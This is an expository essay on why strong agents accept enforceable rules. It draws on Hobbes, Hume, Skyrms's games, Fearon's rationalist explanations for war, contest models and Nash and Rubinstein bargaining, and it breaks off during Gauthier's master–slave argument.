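# When powerful agents prefer enforceable rules to unconstrained competition

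## What it means for the strong to accept rules

Agents with unequal power sometimes settle their dealings by force and sometimes by rules that bind them all. Political philosophers have long asked why the stronger agents would choose rules, and economists, political scientists and game theorists (who study choices whose results depend on what others choose) have since taken up the question. The agents may be people, factions, firms, states or, in recent work, AI systems. The stronger of two agents is the one that would get more without an agreement, if both used whatever force or leverage they had.

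Some parties strong enough to take what they want have set up courts and parliaments that could rule against them, even though a rule seems only to reduce their winnings. William of Orange landed in England with an army in 1688 and took the crown the next year together with a declaration of what the crown could not do.

The puzzle is why a strong agent would accept rules out of self-interest. If a victor spares the weak out of pity, or keeps a promise because breaking it would be wrong, the pity or the principle explains the restraint. Here, "self-interested" therefore describes an agent that considers only its own gains and losses, though it may look far into the future. Real agents often have moral motives as well, which may or may not support the same rules.

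In Plato's *Republic*, the sceptical case comes from Glaucon, a young Athenian who does not believe it and wants Socrates to refute it. In his account, people find that suffering wrong harms them more than doing wrong benefits them. Those too weak to do wrong without also suffering it agree to do neither, and they call the terms of their agreement justice. Anyone who could do wrong safely would be mad to join. Glaucon adds the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. The ring removes the risk of punishment but does not make the shepherd any stronger.

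### Settlement, enforcement and impartiality

Whether the strong accept rules involves three separate questions. The first is whether the stronger party prefers a settlement to a fight, which depends on whether there is a bargaining range, a set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. The second is whether it accepts enforcement against itself. A rule is enforceable in this sense only if breaking it brings a loss that the breaker cannot simply refuse to bear. The third is whether the rules are impartial, meaning that they apply to every party regardless of its strength and that no party controls the judge in its own case.

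The answers can differ within a single case. A conqueror who takes a yearly tribute instead of burning the town has settled, but nobody can hold the conqueror to the agreed sum. A court of nobles may enforce its judgments on every noble and still refuse to hear a peasant's complaint.

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that everyone has reason to settle, but he thought the law should bind powerful subjects and not the sovereign, the person or assembly holding supreme power. In the chapter *Of Civill Lawes*, he argued that the sovereign is not subject to the law because whoever can repeal a law can get free of it at will, and "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Four chapters later, in *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*, he wanted the courts to treat the rich and mighty exactly as they treat the poor. His reason was partly prudential.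 He thought impunity makes the great insolent, their insolence makes others hate them, and people who hate them eventually try to pull them down, even if the state falls too. The sovereign also owes the people equity, but answers for it only to God.

Wallis and North (2013) observe that many governments enact rules that are impersonal on paper but lack the capacity to enforce them impartially. In *Lineages of the Rule of Law*, Stephen Holmes (2003) distinguishes predictability from equality before the law, and asks why a government that already holds the means of repression would make its own behaviour predictable. It may do so to gain cooperation, but it does not follow that it wants equality. Holmes also expects people who live by plunder to resist clear rules of any kind. The existence of a parliament or a court is therefore weak evidence that the powerful have accepted limits.

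### Hobbes on rough equality

Hobbes's reason for settling is that even the strong are physically vulnerable. He grants in chapter 13 that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but denies that this gives them a secure advantage, because the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" in the same danger.

This equality at first makes matters worse. People of similar ability have similar hopes, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Each knows the other may attack, so the most reasonable defence is to attack first. Even people content with modest holdings have to expand, because others will not stop expanding and defence alone does not work for long. Hobbes names competition, mistrust and glory as the causes of quarrel. He defines war as the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight, just as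 bad weather means more than a shower or two.

For Hobbes, equality also gives people a reason to leave the state of nature. While everyone claims a right to everything, nobody can expect to live out a natural span, "how strong or wise soever he be". It is therefore rational for each person to give up that right if others do too, since anyone who disarms alone becomes prey. Hobbes thinks promises alone don't hold people for long, because their strength comes from fear of what happens when they are broken, so he wants a common power that everybody fears.

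Hobbes recognized that his argument for a common power is weaker for the strong. He compared kings, who have no common power over them, to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but he thought this less miserable than the war of individuals because it also protects the industry of the kings' subjects. An agent that can protect what it values has less need of a common judge. In the chapter on the kingdom of God, Hobbes wrote that a man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. The case for peace therefore depends on the fact that even the strongest people have to sleep and weaker people can combine against them.

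### Three games in a rowing boat

Hobbes's condition, that laying down arms makes sense only if others do the same, has a precise form in game theory. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, explains the relevant games with two men in a boat. In the easiest version they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each prefers to row whether or not the other does. If 4 is the best outcome for a man and 1 the worst, his payoffs might be these (the other man's are the mirror image):

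| | Other rows | Other rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Row** | 4 | 2 |
| **Rest** | 3 | 1 |

Both men rowing is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing his choice if the other keeps rowing, so nobody has to enforce the arrangement.

Now take away the dinner, and suppose that each man would rather rest whatever the other does, although both would rather row together than sit still together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which gets its name from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Skyrms uses these numbers:

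| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 2 |

A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 2, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that players with any goals, selfish or not, can face the same problem.

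In the remaining version the men sit side by side with one oar each, and a lone rower only turns the boat in circles. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
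|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter's best choice depends on how much they trust the other to hunt stag. If the other is equally likely to hunt either, hunting stag is worth 2 on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so a cautious player hunts hare. Hunting stag is better only if the chance that the other does too is above three quarters.

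Skyrms thinks that the social contract takes people from one equilibrium to another. Lawlessness must be an equilibrium, or it would be easy to leave, and life under the contract must be one too, or the contract would fall apart. Such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that every party with the power to break it finds it worthwhile to keep, without an outside enforcer. No outsider is strong enough to police the strongest party in a group, so any court or parliament that restrains that party must itself be part of an arrangement that the party, and any others able to destroy the arrangement, have reason to maintain.

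How a group moves from one equilibrium to the other is harder to explain. In the models that Skyrms reviews, players who meet at random and copy the most successful strategy drift back to hare hunting if nearly everyone hunts hare. Even with small random changes of strategy, they spend almost all their time hunting hare. If players can choose their partners, stag hunters find one another and prosper, and the rest slowly imitate them. In another model, a central figure deals with everybody and seldom changes strategy. When that figure switches to stag, the others probably follow within two rounds, but a switch to hare spreads just as fast, and the group ends up dividing its time about equally between the two. A well-placed party can therefore lead a group into cooperation, but this model includes no motive for it to do so.

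### What repeated dealing can sustain

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if they helped each other with the harvest. But the farmer whose corn ripens second doesn't expect the favour to be returned, so he doesn't help, and both lose their crops. Hume argued that a farmer who expects to need help again will return a favour even if he feels no kindness toward his neighbour. Promises work the same way, because people who make them accept that they will never be trusted again if they break them. Hume added that friends still do each other favours outside this self-interested exchange, and that people later come to keep their word out of moral sentiment as well as self-interest.

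Game theorists make the argument exact with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth today. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. The discount factor can reflect impatience or the chance that the dealings will end before next period. The mathematician John Nash noted in comments on a 1950 experiment that the two are equivalent.

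Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma above, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate (3), T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (4), and P the payoff when both defect (2). Keeping faith brings R every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in all. Breaking faith brings T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping faith is at least as good when

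δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these numbers the threshold is one half. At δ = 0.6 the totals come out as follows, where "trigger" stands for cooperating until the other defects:

| | Other plays trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt. As Skyrms puts it, repetition has transformed the problem of cooperation without solving it, because a player still needs some confidence in the other. At δ = 0.6, trigger is the better choice only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to play it too. At δ = 0.9, any chance of more than one in nine is enough, so a longer future makes cooperation worthwhile even when a player has much less trust in the other.

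Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Self-enforcing terms may also be far from impartial, because patient players can sustain almost any division that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, including very lopsided ones.

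### Hume's weaker creatures

All of this assumes that the other side can do something in return. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume dropped that assumption by imagining a species living among humans, rational but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly provoked. Humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and the creatures could hold no property that humans were bound to respect: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

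The conclusion follows from Hume's view that rules of justice exist because they are useful. People don't need property when everything is abundant, and they stop respecting it in emergencies such as a shipwreck. An honest person who falls among ruffians likewise grabs whatever sword is nearest. The *Treatise* gives two conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. The *Enquiry* adds a limit on inequality, which Annette Baier calls a modified Hobbesian condition in *Hume on Resentment* (1980). Each party must be able to make others feel its resentment. This doesn't require equal strength, since a party with a tenth of its rival's force meets the condition if it can do damage that the rival would make concessions to avoid.

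So Hobbes and Hume apply much the same test, and differ mainly over who fails it. Hobbes thought that no human being does. Hume thought that animals were in the position of the creatures, and then discussed cases in which people had treated other people that way. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of America "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them, and that the Europeans threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". That phrase is awkward for his account, because humanity was the only protection he had left the creatures. Hume also thought that men, when united, have enough force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women commonly break up the men's alliance and win a share of rights. His explanation by charm and address has dated badly, but the underlying idea that a weaker group can gain by dividing the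 stronger one still holds up.

The weaker the creatures are, the more patient the stronger side must be to keep an agreement. P is the stronger side's disagreement payoff, which it gets while no agreement is in force. When P is 2, the stronger side will keep the agreement if its discount factor is at least one half. The threshold rises to two thirds when P is 2.5, and to 1 when P is 3, the value of cooperation itself, at which point no amount of patience is enough. For Hume's humans, P is higher still, because they can take everything today and again tomorrow. They do not prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The two players in a dilemma may have different payoffs, but both must have that preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

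Any self-interested account of why the strong accept rules has to answer this case, in which Hume doubts that the stronger side has a reason to agree to anything. John Rawls and David Gauthier later disagreed about how far unequal power should shape the terms of an agreement, a question that arises only if both sides have a reason to make one. Hume's doubt depends on his stipulation that "no inconvenience ever results from the exercise of a power" so firmly established, so an answer has to show how using that power could harm the stronger side. Taking by force may destroy part of the prize, or the weak may produce less when they cannot keep what they make. Others who see the taking may refuse to trust the taker or may join in punishing it. The stronger side may also lose its power later.

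## When a settlement pays the stronger side more than a fight

Unlike Hume's humans, who lose nothing by using their power over the weaker creatures, most strong parties have to spend money and lives to overcome resistance. If the two sides agreed on a division beforehand, they could share what the fight would have consumed. The stronger side's gain from settling depends on how large that amount is, and economists have a simple model for calculating the gain.

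### The cost of a contest

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as a situation in which parties choose costly inputs and use them against one another. The inputs may be soldiers, but they may also be lawyers or lobbyists. A contest function turns each side's spending into its chance of winning. In one simple version, the stronger side spends x, the weaker side spends y, and the stronger side wins with probability

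kx/(kx + y).

Here k is the stronger side's advantage. If k is 4 and both sides spend the same amount, the stronger side wins four times out of five.

Suppose that the winner takes a prize worth V and that neither side gets back what it spent. The stronger side then expects V × kx/(kx + y) − x, and the weaker side expects V × y/(kx + y) − y. Each side keeps spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings. The stronger side reaches that point when kVy/(kx + y)² = 1, and the weaker side when kVx/(kx + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, and substituting one for the other gives

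x = y = kV/(1 + k)².

So the two sides spend the same amount however unequal they are, but both spend less as the gap widens, because the result is less in doubt. For a prize of 100:

| Advantage k | Stronger side's chance | Each side spends | Stronger side nets | Weaker side nets | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 80% | 16 | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.99 | 98.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

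When k is 4, the two sides waste a total of 32 by fighting. Any division that gives the stronger side more than 64 and less than 96 would leave both better off. If they split the saved 32 equally, the stronger side would get 80 and the weaker side 20. When k is 99, they waste only 1.98, so even if the stronger side kept the whole saving, it would gain only about 2 per cent by settling. The gain from settling shrinks toward zero as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger, and Hume's creatures are the extreme case.

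But a side that is almost certain to win can still face a large bill. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate by Stiglitz and Bilmes that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States alone between 4 and 6 trillion dollars, or 25 to 40 per cent of its yearly output at the time. Fighting also damages the prize. Benmelech and Monteiro, whom they also cite, found that countries in civil wars lost about 20 per cent of GDP over ten years compared with similar countries at peace. The contest model leaves out this kind of damage, so it probably understates what many strong parties would save by settling.

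A settlement doesn't save the whole cost of a fight if both sides have to stay armed to enforce it. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) considers two equal sides that buy arms first and then either fight or divide the prize. Suppose the prize is 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If they expect to fight, each spends 20 on arms and ends up with 20 on average. If they expect to divide the prize in proportion to their arms, each spends 25 to improve its bargaining position and ends up with 25. That is better than war, but each could have had 50 if neither had armed.

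They can't just split the prize evenly and buy no arms, because either side could then buy a few weapons, seize the prize and keep the 80 of 100 that survived the war. In the version of this model that Skaperdas and Vaidya use, an unarmed peace holds only if war destroys at least half of the prize. If war destroys a fifth, the least arms spending that keeps the peace is 5 by each side, which leaves each with 45.

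### Why costly wars still happen

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war hurts both sides. In his model, state A wins the whole prize, worth 1, with probability p, and war costs the two states c(A) and c(B). A therefore expects p − c(A) from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − c(B). Both prefer a settlement if A's share falls within the bargaining range, between p − c(A) and p + c(B). For example, if two people are dividing $100 and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds, the fight is worth $30 to each. Both would rather accept any split that gives each of them more than $30.

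The argument holds even when the sides are unequal in strength, provided that the prize can be divided and neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. The width of the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war depends on their combined losses from fighting rather than on the odds of winning, so even a very strong side may have good reason to settle if victory would bring heavy losses. Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties might still fail to reach such a settlement.

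One obstacle to a settlement is private information. If both people in the example are sure they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Rational parties with the same information ought to agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, such as its own battle plan or its willingness to endure a long war. It could share what it knows, but the other side has reason to doubt it, since every party has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a battle plan may ruin the plan. Fearon thinks a small group may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, and gives Finland and the Chechens as examples.

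A commitment problem can also prevent a settlement. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one would later do better by breaking it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who prefer peace to a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealing doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Among states, no peace can hold if the advantage of striking first, measured as the increase in the chance of victory, is larger than the combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. Even the leaders of July 1914, who thought striking first was a great advantage, had previously been at peace while holding the same weapons.

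The remaining reason is that some goods can't be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this less convincing, because the parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, or take turns. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is also a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds as a war but without the destruction, but the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

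Powell also thinks private information is a poor explanation for long wars. After a few years of fighting, each side has a fairly accurate idea of what the other can do, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In 1939, Britain came closer to war as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance still plays a large part in whether a particular dispute ends in fighting.

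### Attacking while the odds are good

A strong party that expects to become weaker faces an especially serious commitment problem. Suppose that two sides divide a pie worth 1 every year and that the discount factor is 0.9. The whole stream of pies is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A war would destroy 20 per cent of every year's pie for good, and the winner would take the rest. The stronger side would win now with probability 0.8, so an immediate war is worth

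0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4.

If it waits, the best it can get this year is the whole pie, worth 1. From next year the rival would win a war with probability r. The rival could therefore secure 0.8 × r × 10 = 8r by fighting, and would accept no less in a settlement. That leaves the declining side with at most 10 − 8r, which is worth 9 − 7.2r today. Waiting is thus worth at most

1 + 9 − 7.2r = 10 − 7.2r.

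This is less than 6.4 when r is greater than 0.5, so the declining side gains by attacking now if it expects its own odds to fall below one half.

| Its odds from next year | War now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 7.12 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 6.40 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 5.68 |

In every row, some deals would leave both sides better off than war. If the declining side took 70 per cent of each year's pie for ever, it would have 7 and the rival would have 3, while war now would give them 6.4 and 1.6. But if the rival's odds of winning rise to 0.6 next year, it could get 4.8 by fighting and would no longer accept 3. Both sides can see this in advance. Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great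 powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Patience makes this problem worse, although it made cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The gains from victory last for years, and a patient side gives those years more weight. With a discount factor of 0.5, the declining side would attack only if it expected its chance of winning to fall below 0.1. As the discount factor approaches 1, that threshold rises toward 0.55.

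Even if neither side expects to decline, both can prefer war because victory ends the need to arm. In an example from Skaperdas, two equal states divide 100 units in each of two periods and each spends 20 on arms, so peace gives each of them 30 per period. War destroys 20 units and gives each an expected 20 in the first period. The winner then needs no arms and keeps all 100 units in the second period, so each side's expected payoff for that period is 50. Both prefer war if the discount factor is above one half. Powell finds the same concern in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower, who worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

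These examples fix in advance how much a war destroys. *The Costs of Conflict* criticizes such models for treating a fistfight as just as destructive as a battle with tanks. If heavier arms do more damage, war between well-armed rivals may be less attractive than it appears in these examples.

A rising party can sometimes prevent an attack by making itself weaker. Fearon notes that it may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, as states did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. A promise to stay moderate is worth much less, because the rising party will have more power to break it later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to states that expect a rival to develop artificial superintelligence.

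### Who fights harder

The stronger side in the contest model is better at fighting, but a side that is merely richer may not have that advantage. Suppose one side has 200 units of resources, the other has 100, and each can use them to produce goods or buy arms. The two then divide all the goods in proportion to their arms. In this version of the model that Skaperdas sets out, both buy 75 units of arms, which takes three quarters of the poorer side's resources but only three eighths of the richer side's. Together they produce 150 units of goods, and each gets 75. The richer side loses its lead, and both end up with less than if their property had been secure.

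*The Paradox of Power*, by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, explains that poorer contenders have a reason to put relatively more effort into conflict, so they often improve their position relative to richer ones. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a modest lead in arms brings a large advantage in the result. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the idea in 24 experiments with 279 subjects and found support for it. A wealthy party that expects to win because it is wealthy may therefore overestimate what it would get without a settlement.

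Productivity can be a disadvantage too. In a 1992 model by Skaperdas, restated by Skaperdas and Vaidya, two people contribute to a joint product and their arms determine who gets it. The more productive person gives up more output by spending time on arms, so that person arms less and ends up with the smaller share. Skaperdas and Vaidya compare this with the knights and lords who lived better than the peasants they ruled.

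In the same model, people can cooperate without property rights or police if arms are not very effective and both sides contribute a good deal to the joint product. Suppose that the joint product is 100, that two unarmed people each have an even chance of getting it, and that either can raise their chance by 0.15 of a percentage point, which is worth 0.15, by moving 1 per cent of their resources into arms. Arming also reduces the joint product, and the person who arms bears half of the loss. If the two contribute 60 and 40 to the product, the first would lose 0.3 by arming and the second 0.2, so neither gains by it. If they contribute 80 and 20, the less productive person would lose only 0.1, and therefore arms.

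### Peace on terms that follow strength

A strong party that settles to avoid what it would lose by fighting has a reason to keep the peace only while the terms give it at least as much as fighting would. When k is 4, it might agree to take 80 of the 100 units. If k later rises to 99, fighting would bring it 98.01, so it would no longer have a reason to respect the old division. An impartial rule would apply to it the same way before and after the change.

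The settlement also needs no judge because, as Skaperdas observes, the threat of war enforces it. This threat protects the weaker side only to the extent that the weaker side can make war damaging for the stronger one. A conqueror who takes a yearly tribute, for example, settles on these terms without submitting to a court. The bargaining range usually contains many possible divisions, and the losses from fighting do not by themselves determine which one the two sides will choose.

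## How unequal power shapes the terms of agreement

Two sides that both prefer a settlement to a fight still have to choose among many possible settlements. In the contest where the stronger side had a fourfold advantage, its share of the 100 units could be anything from 64 to 96. Economists usually predict 80, which splits equally what the two sides save by not fighting. John Nash derived that prediction from a few assumptions about rational bargainers.

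### Splitting the gain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two highly rational people would agree to if they knew each other's preferences and bargained equally well. He measured what each person gets in utility, a number that captures preferences among outcomes and among gambles between them. He assumed that the two would never settle on one outcome if another were better for both, and that people in identical positions would get identical payoffs. Ruling out options they would not have chosen anyway should make no difference, and neither should the scale on which each person's utility is measured. Nash proved that only one solution meets all these conditions. The two choose the outcome that maximizes

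(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs.

Suppose that two sides are dividing 100 units of money, and that without a deal the stronger would have 60 and the weaker 10. If the stronger side gets x, the product is (x − 60)(90 − x). It is largest at x = 75, where it equals 15 × 15 = 225. At x = 80 it is only 20 × 10 = 200. The solution is therefore 75 and 25. Both sides gain 15 from the deal, but the stronger one gets three times as much in total. Its share works out as

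50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2,

so each extra unit of advantage without a deal is worth half a unit within it.

The gains are equal only if each side values every unit of money the same. A poor party may care far more about the first few units than about later ones. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units and neither gets anything without a deal. The richer side's utility rises in proportion to its money, and the poorer side's utility is the square root of its share, y. The product of their utilities is then (100 − y)√y, which is largest when y is 33.3, so the poorer side gets a third of the money even though neither side has threatened the other.

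Control over the procedure can matter even more. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* points out that a party that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand can claim nearly the whole gain. In the example above, the stronger side would demand almost 90. If the weaker side had the same power, it would demand almost 40.

### Choosing a threat

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's welfare without consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends the theory to threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. The two then bargain as before, with the results of those threats as their disagreement payoffs.

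Since the stronger side's share depends on d₁ − d₂, a threat raises a side's share if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. If the stronger side can threaten to reduce the weaker side's disagreement payoff from 10 to 0 while losing 5 itself, its share rises from 75 to 77.5. If the weaker side can instead threaten sabotage that would reduce its own payoff by 5 and the stronger side's by 25, the disagreement payoffs become 35 and 5, and the weaker side's share rises from 25 to 35. Hume thought that rules of justice extend only to creatures able to make others feel their resentment, and Nash's model shows how much that ability adds to a side's share.

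Each side may doubt the other's threat, because carrying it out would also hurt the side that made it. This is a weakness of Nash's model, which deals with a single negotiation. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to repeated dealings with contracts and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

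The philosopher Richard Braithwaite applied bargaining theory to a quarrel between neighbours. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he imagined Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, who can hear each other through the wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives these payoffs, with Luke's first:

| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
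|---|---|---|
| **Luke plays** | 0, 1/9 | 1, 2/9 |
| **Luke is silent** | 1/2, 1 | 1/6, 0 |

Luke and Matthew would each most like to play alone. Luke's worst outcome is for both to play at once, while Matthew's is silence. Matthew therefore has a threat advantage: he loses less if they fail to agree. This advantage comes from being less bothered by noise, not from greater wealth or a greater capacity for violence. In Nash's 1953 bargaining model, each man's best threat is to play, so the disagreement payoffs are those for both playing at once.

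The two could share the evenings so that only one of them plays at a time. Nash's solution gives Luke 1 evening in 14. Braithwaite preferred a method he adapted from the mathematician Howard Raiffa. It finds how far ahead one man would be if each tried to maximise his advantage over the other, then improves both men's positions without changing that lead. This gives Luke 17 evenings in 43. The philosopher David Gauthier, who built a moral theory on bargaining, favoured giving each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, which gives Luke 4 evenings in 11.

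| Method | Luke's evenings | Matthew's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7% | 93% |
| Gauthier | 36% | 64% |
| Braithwaite | 40% | 60% |

All three methods favour Matthew, but they put widely different values on his advantage. Braithwaite's answer also requires a common unit for measuring the two men's satisfaction. Patrick Suppes (1958), who admired the lecture, objected in his review for *The Journal of Philosophy* that Braithwaite defended this unit almost entirely with geometry, which was unlikely to persuade the musicians.

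Now suppose that their landlord forbids both men to play until they agree, so that failure to agree means silence. Nash's solution then gives Luke 13 of 42 evenings, or 31 per cent. The ban applies equally to both men, but it removes Matthew's threat and more than quadruples Luke's share. A strong party may therefore oppose an impartial rule that it would never need to break, because the rule weakens its position in later bargaining.

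### Leaving the table

In Nash's formula, a better alternative always brings a better deal, but a better outside option, which is what a party gets if it leaves the negotiation for good, may not. The difference appears in a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two sides take turns making offers and both lose from delay.

Suppose each side has a discount factor of 0.99 per round, and whoever makes an offer can keep x out of 100. The other side could refuse, make its own offer next round and keep x, which is worth 0.99x now. It will accept no less than that, so x = 100 − 0.99x, which gives x ≈ 50.25. As the rounds get shorter, the division approaches an even split.

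Now let the stronger side leave for good after refusing an offer and collect 40 elsewhere. It can get about 50 by staying, so the weaker side has no reason to believe that it will leave, and the division doesn't change. If it could collect 60 elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept less. The weaker side then has to offer 60, but no more, and keeps 40. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky explained in 1986 that the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula should be what the parties get while the talks drag on, if delay is what pushes them to agree. An outside option only sets a minimum. With nothing for the weaker side unless there is a deal, the two treatments give these divisions:

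| What the stronger side can get without a deal | If it gets this while talks continue | If it gets this only by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 40 | 70 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 | 80 and 20 | 60 and 40 |

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested two predictions about how bargaining is affected by an outside option, meaning what a bargainer could get by leaving the negotiation. Economists had often put outside options straight into Nash's formula, which predicts that a better option brings a larger share. The alternative was that an option makes no difference unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. This alternative prediction performed well against the conventional one, so at least in that setting, a valuable outside option did not automatically bring a larger share.

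The effect of military power on the terms depends on whether using it would end the negotiations. A navy that can blockade a port during negotiations improves its side's terms by lowering the other side's payoff until they agree. The threat of an invasion that would end the negotiations only guarantees the stronger side what the invasion would be worth. If that is less than the stronger side would get from a deal anyway, the threat adds nothing. If it is more, the deal must match it, but the weaker side keeps everything that peace adds. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a similar result for bargaining among several parties, in which what a group could get on its own limits the possible deals but does not serve as a baseline for dividing the gains.

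A side that can wait longer for a deal has another advantage. If the stronger side's discount factor is 0.95 and the weaker side's is 0.9, the stronger side gets 69% of the gains when it makes the first offer and about 66% when it doesn't, even if neither side has an alternative to agreement.

### Which starting point counts

In the models, the disagreement payoffs are given. Contractarian philosophers, who justify moral or political rules by an agreement among the people who live under them, have to decide which payoffs to use. Suppose two people could each produce 35 working alone, but the stronger one takes 25 from the other, leaving them with 60 and 10. Cooperation would give them 100 to share.

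The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), starts from what each person could hold in anarchy, after everyone has produced, stolen and defended what they can. People first agree to disarm, which frees the effort they spend on attack and defence. In the example, the two parties hold 60 and 10 before bargaining and 75 and 25 after it, each gaining 15. Buchanan accepted that if people were unequal enough, the contract might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong and keeping a little more than they could in anarchy.

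Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) excludes from the starting point for bargaining whatever a person has gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. The two parties then start with 35 each and end with 50 each. People still keep the benefit of their own talents and work, so someone who could produce 45 alone would get more than someone who could produce 25.

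*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes John Rawls's view that a fair agreement between free and equal persons "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time. Rawls has people choose principles without knowing their own wealth, talents or strength, so nobody can use these advantages as leverage. He objected to Braithwaite's division of evenings because Matthew gets more of them merely for preferring noise to silence.

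The philosopher Brian Barry also objected to theories that base justice on mutual advantage. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 127*, he argued that the parties' starting positions decide the outcome, so an agreement between unequal parties reproduces their inequality. Barry and Rawls ask what would be fair, and a selfish strong party can reply that it doesn't care. Gauthier attempts something harder by arguing that self-interest itself gives people a reason to reject terms that rest on coercion.

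### Would the weak keep a coerced bargain?

Gauthier makes the argument with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend a great deal on guards, and the slaves work badly under threat. Both groups could gain if the masters gave up force and the slaves agreed to keep serving them. But once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, since only the threat of force made the terms attractive.

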